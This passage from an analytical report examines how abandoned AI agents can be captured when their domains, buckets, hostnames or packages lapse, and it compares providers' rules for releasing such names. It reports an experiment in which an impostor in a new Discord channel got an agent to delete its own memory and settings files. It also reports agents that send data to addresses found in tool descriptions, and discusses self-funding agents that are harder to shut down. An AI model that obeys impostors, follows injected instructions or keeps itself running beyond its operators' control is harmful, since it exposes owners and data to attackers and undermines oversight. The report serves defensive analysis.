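Four of the seven names depend on money: the domain, the server name based on it, the bucket and the Azure hostname. An agent whose payment card still works and has money on it could keep all four, and might not have to do anything. If the customer has turned on automatic renewal, GoDaddy tries to renew most domains with the saved card on the day of expiry and again 12 days later.

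Some operators already give agents wallets and prepaid cards, according to ClawBeat's *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (2026), a summary of a 404 Media article. It also mentions an agent called Kudzu that failed to earn money while incurring computing costs, so giving an agent a card does not ensure that it has an income.

With the bills paid, only the PyPI package could still be transferred to someone else. An agent with the right credentials could probably prevent that too, by publishing a small update once a year or answering the administrators' emails. PyPI's 2018 policy was not written with replies from agents in mind, and an administrator might reasonably assume that a fluent email from an agent came from the owner.

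Payment delays the release of a name but doesn't prevent it. When the money runs out, the sequence in the neglect table starts, only on later dates. If the agent is still running by then, fewer people will probably remember what it is for. An operator can buy a similar delay without giving the agent any money, because a .com registration can run for up to ten years. On 1 January 2027 the volunteer could have renewed the domain for nine more years, moving its expiry to 1 March 2036. This would also have protected the server name, but not the bucket or the hostname.

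An agent that pays its own costs is also harder to stop. Hu and Fangting point out that logging, oversight, incident response and liability all depend on the person who runs an agent. When that person dies, an agent on a public blockchain that nobody controls loses this link but keeps running. In their fictional standard, the agent could pass to heirs or to a commons. Without such an arrangement, a self-funding agent stops others from claiming its names, including anyone who wants to use them to shut it down.

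### Reports of real takeovers

As of early December 2026, there is no known public report of a stranger taking over an AI agent through a reclaimed name. Akamai, a web delivery and security company, warns that agents inherit the old risk of DNS records pointing to abandoned cloud resources, but its warning is not evidence that such a takeover has happened.

Some agents are reportedly left running. The Arrakis study of dormant agents, covered by Pogorelec, found that 19% of the agents examined had non-expiring keys or tokens written into their settings. A stranger who captured a name used by one of these agents could therefore find the agent's access still working years later. About 70% were connected to at least one sensitive service, such as cloud storage. The study also found agents that sent requests to addresses they found in tool descriptions. Such an agent could send data wherever the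 new owner of a captured MCP server chose.

TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe* reports that the security firm Infoblox counted roughly 65,000 expired domains re-registered each day in the first half of 2026. One buyer, which Infoblox calls Sable Squirrel, controls more than 10,000 domains and has spent an estimated $7 million or more on expired names for their traffic and reputation. *Week 9* (2026), from Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes companies and associations whose abandoned websites reappeared under fraudsters' control, sometimes as near-perfect copies. A small charity's old domain would fit this pattern well.

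AI software has also depended on names that anyone could claim. TrendAI found that the storage account name azuremlpackages was free to register, although scripts in Microsoft's repositories still installed a machine learning package from that account. An attacker could have registered the name and run code on the machines of people building AI systems. TrendAI does not describe any attack that used this name.

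*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes the closest experiment, in which someone on the chat service Discord adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent already knew the owner, it noticed that the permanent user ID didn't match and refused to comply. The impostor then opened a new private channel, where the agent couldn't see the earlier conversation. There it relied on the display name and tone, and obeyed an order to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character.

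Nobody reclaimed an abandoned identifier in that test, and the agent's owner was still around. But the agent was safe while it compared a permanent number and lost its files when it relied on a reusable name. S3's owner check makes the same difference for a bucket.

The lack of a reported takeover is weak evidence that none has happened, because victims usually discover such attacks and nobody is watching an abandoned agent. However, attackers look for names with a lot of traffic, so an agent that connects once a night is a poor target. Someone who buys domains in bulk is more likely to acquire the agent by accident and discover it when it requests instructions.

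Some companies might detect this from their own networks. *Echoes of the Past* (Muzammil, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) presents EchoLoc, a system that looks for malicious re-registered domains in the DNS traffic of businesses. Because it monitors the network, it could detect an agent that everyone had forgotten. The charity's office is unlikely to have such a system.

### Which rules protect the agent best

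The five kinds of rule are easiest to compare by applying them to a single name. In this example, a stranger could take the name on 1 January if there were no rule, and the capture window would last 334 days. GitHub's retirement rule appears separately because it has a threshold of 100 clones a week.

| Kind of rule | Does it work without a living operator? | Does it cover names created before it? | Does it cover little-used names? | Does it end? | Capture window |
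|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement of every name | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Zero |
| Owner-bound name | Yes, if the operator already has one | No | Yes | No | Zero |
| Discretionary transfer (PyPI) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if staff are careful | When staff approve a request | Up to 134 days |
| Reservation (GitHub accounts, Azure) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 154 to 327 days |
| Grace period (.com) | It delays release, but only the owner can use it to recover the name | Yes | Yes | Yes | 299 days |
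| Retirement above a threshold (GitHub) | Yes | Yes | No | No | 334 days |

How well retirement protects the agent depends on which names a provider retires. If a provider retires every deleted name, nobody can claim the agent's. GitHub's threshold excludes a repository that one agent clones seven times a week, so only the separate 90-day reservation on the account's name delays a stranger. None of the providers in this example retires every deleted name of the kind the agent uses. Google retires every deleted project ID, but the agent doesn't need one.

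Owner-bound names give the same result and are already available at Amazon and Azure. They rank below full retirement here only because the agent's names already exist. Until recently, they also depended on the operator knowing about the risk when creating the resource, but this has begun to change at Azure. In *Azure App Service secure hostname*, Hitarth17 (2026) asked why the web portal no longer offered a choice. Most replies said that new applications created there now get a hashed hostname automatically, and that only people who use the command line or a template still have to ask for one. If the volunteer had built the web application in the portal in August 2026, its row in both tables would have shown a window of zero.

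PyPI's discretionary rule does surprisingly well in this case, delaying a transfer by 200 days, longer than any of the reservations. If nobody applies, the window is zero. But the rule protects a project only while it exists, so an owner who deletes the project removes that protection.

Reservations and grace periods only postpone the capture unless someone uses the extra time. The volunteer's family might recover the domain during its 30-day redemption period, or the charity might notice that the agent has stopped working.

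Microsoft does not publish the length of its cooldown, so the charity cannot find out in advance how long it has to remove the old address. But TrendAI describes a standard Azure function that tells any customer whether a name is available, including App Service names. A stranger can run it every hour and register the hostname as soon as the cooldown ends.

The table leaves out the rule that protected the neglected agent most, GitHub's practice of leaving dormant accounts alone. This practice is free to the owner, works without an operator, covers old and little-used names, and has no end date. But the protection lasts only as long as GitHub keeps the practice and nobody deletes the account or breaks into it.

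### What strict rules would cost

Permanently retiring every abandoned name would prevent capture, but it would also block legitimate reuse, especially of domains. The re-registrations that Infoblox counted made up close to one in five of all new registrations, according to TechRadar. Retirement would have blocked all of them, including those by honest people who wanted a short, memorable name that its last owner no longer needed. Within a few decades, most of the good names under .com could be unusable.

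The loss is small for names that only software reads. Few people would miss the name of a deleted bucket, and nobody would miss a hostname containing a 16-character hash. This is a good reason to treat buckets, hostnames and repositories more strictly than domains.

Strict rules can also make squatting permanent. Today a squatter has to renew a domain every year, so an unprofitable name eventually becomes available again. A free account has no renewal fee, so if the provider never takes back dormant names, a squatter can hold a thousand of them indefinitely. Under full retirement, someone could also register a company's likely future names and delete them, leaving the company unable to use them. Owner-bound names avoid this because a squatter can use up only names that contain their own account number.

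Retiring the name would also make work harder for honest successors. Suppose the volunteer had shared the agent with ten other charities and a new volunteer wanted to fix a bug in all the copies. The easiest way would be to publish a corrected package under the old name, which every copy would install that night. If PyPI retired the name, the new volunteer would have to contact each charity and change each computer. This hardly matters for a single agent in a known office, because anyone who can reach the computer can edit its settings or unplug it.

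Of the rules compared, only PyPI's is meant to distinguish a successor from an attacker. Its review takes staff time, and staff can make mistakes, but a provider that retired most names could use the same kind of review for exceptions.

The most serious objection is that retiring a lapsed domain would prevent defenders from using it to stop a harmful agent. If an abandoned agent reads its orders from a lapsed domain, a defender who registers the domain can order it to stop. Sekoia could observe the PlugX worm because it acquired the address that infected machines were still contacting. If a registry had retired the agent's domain, the agent would get an error every night and might carry on with its last instructions.

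However, even when the public cannot register a name, the organisation that issues it can make an exception, as Microsoft did when it took over the Azure names that TrendAI had reported. A provider could use the same power to point a harmful agent's address at a trusted defender's server. The defender would need the provider's cooperation, and perhaps a court order if the agent is still paying for the name.

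Open release helps defenders much less reliably. It worked in the .mobi case because researchers happened to notice a domain that anyone could have bought in the previous months. Registrars sell a lapsed name to whoever comes first or bids most, so a defender has to register it before buyers such as Sable Squirrel do, or outbid them.
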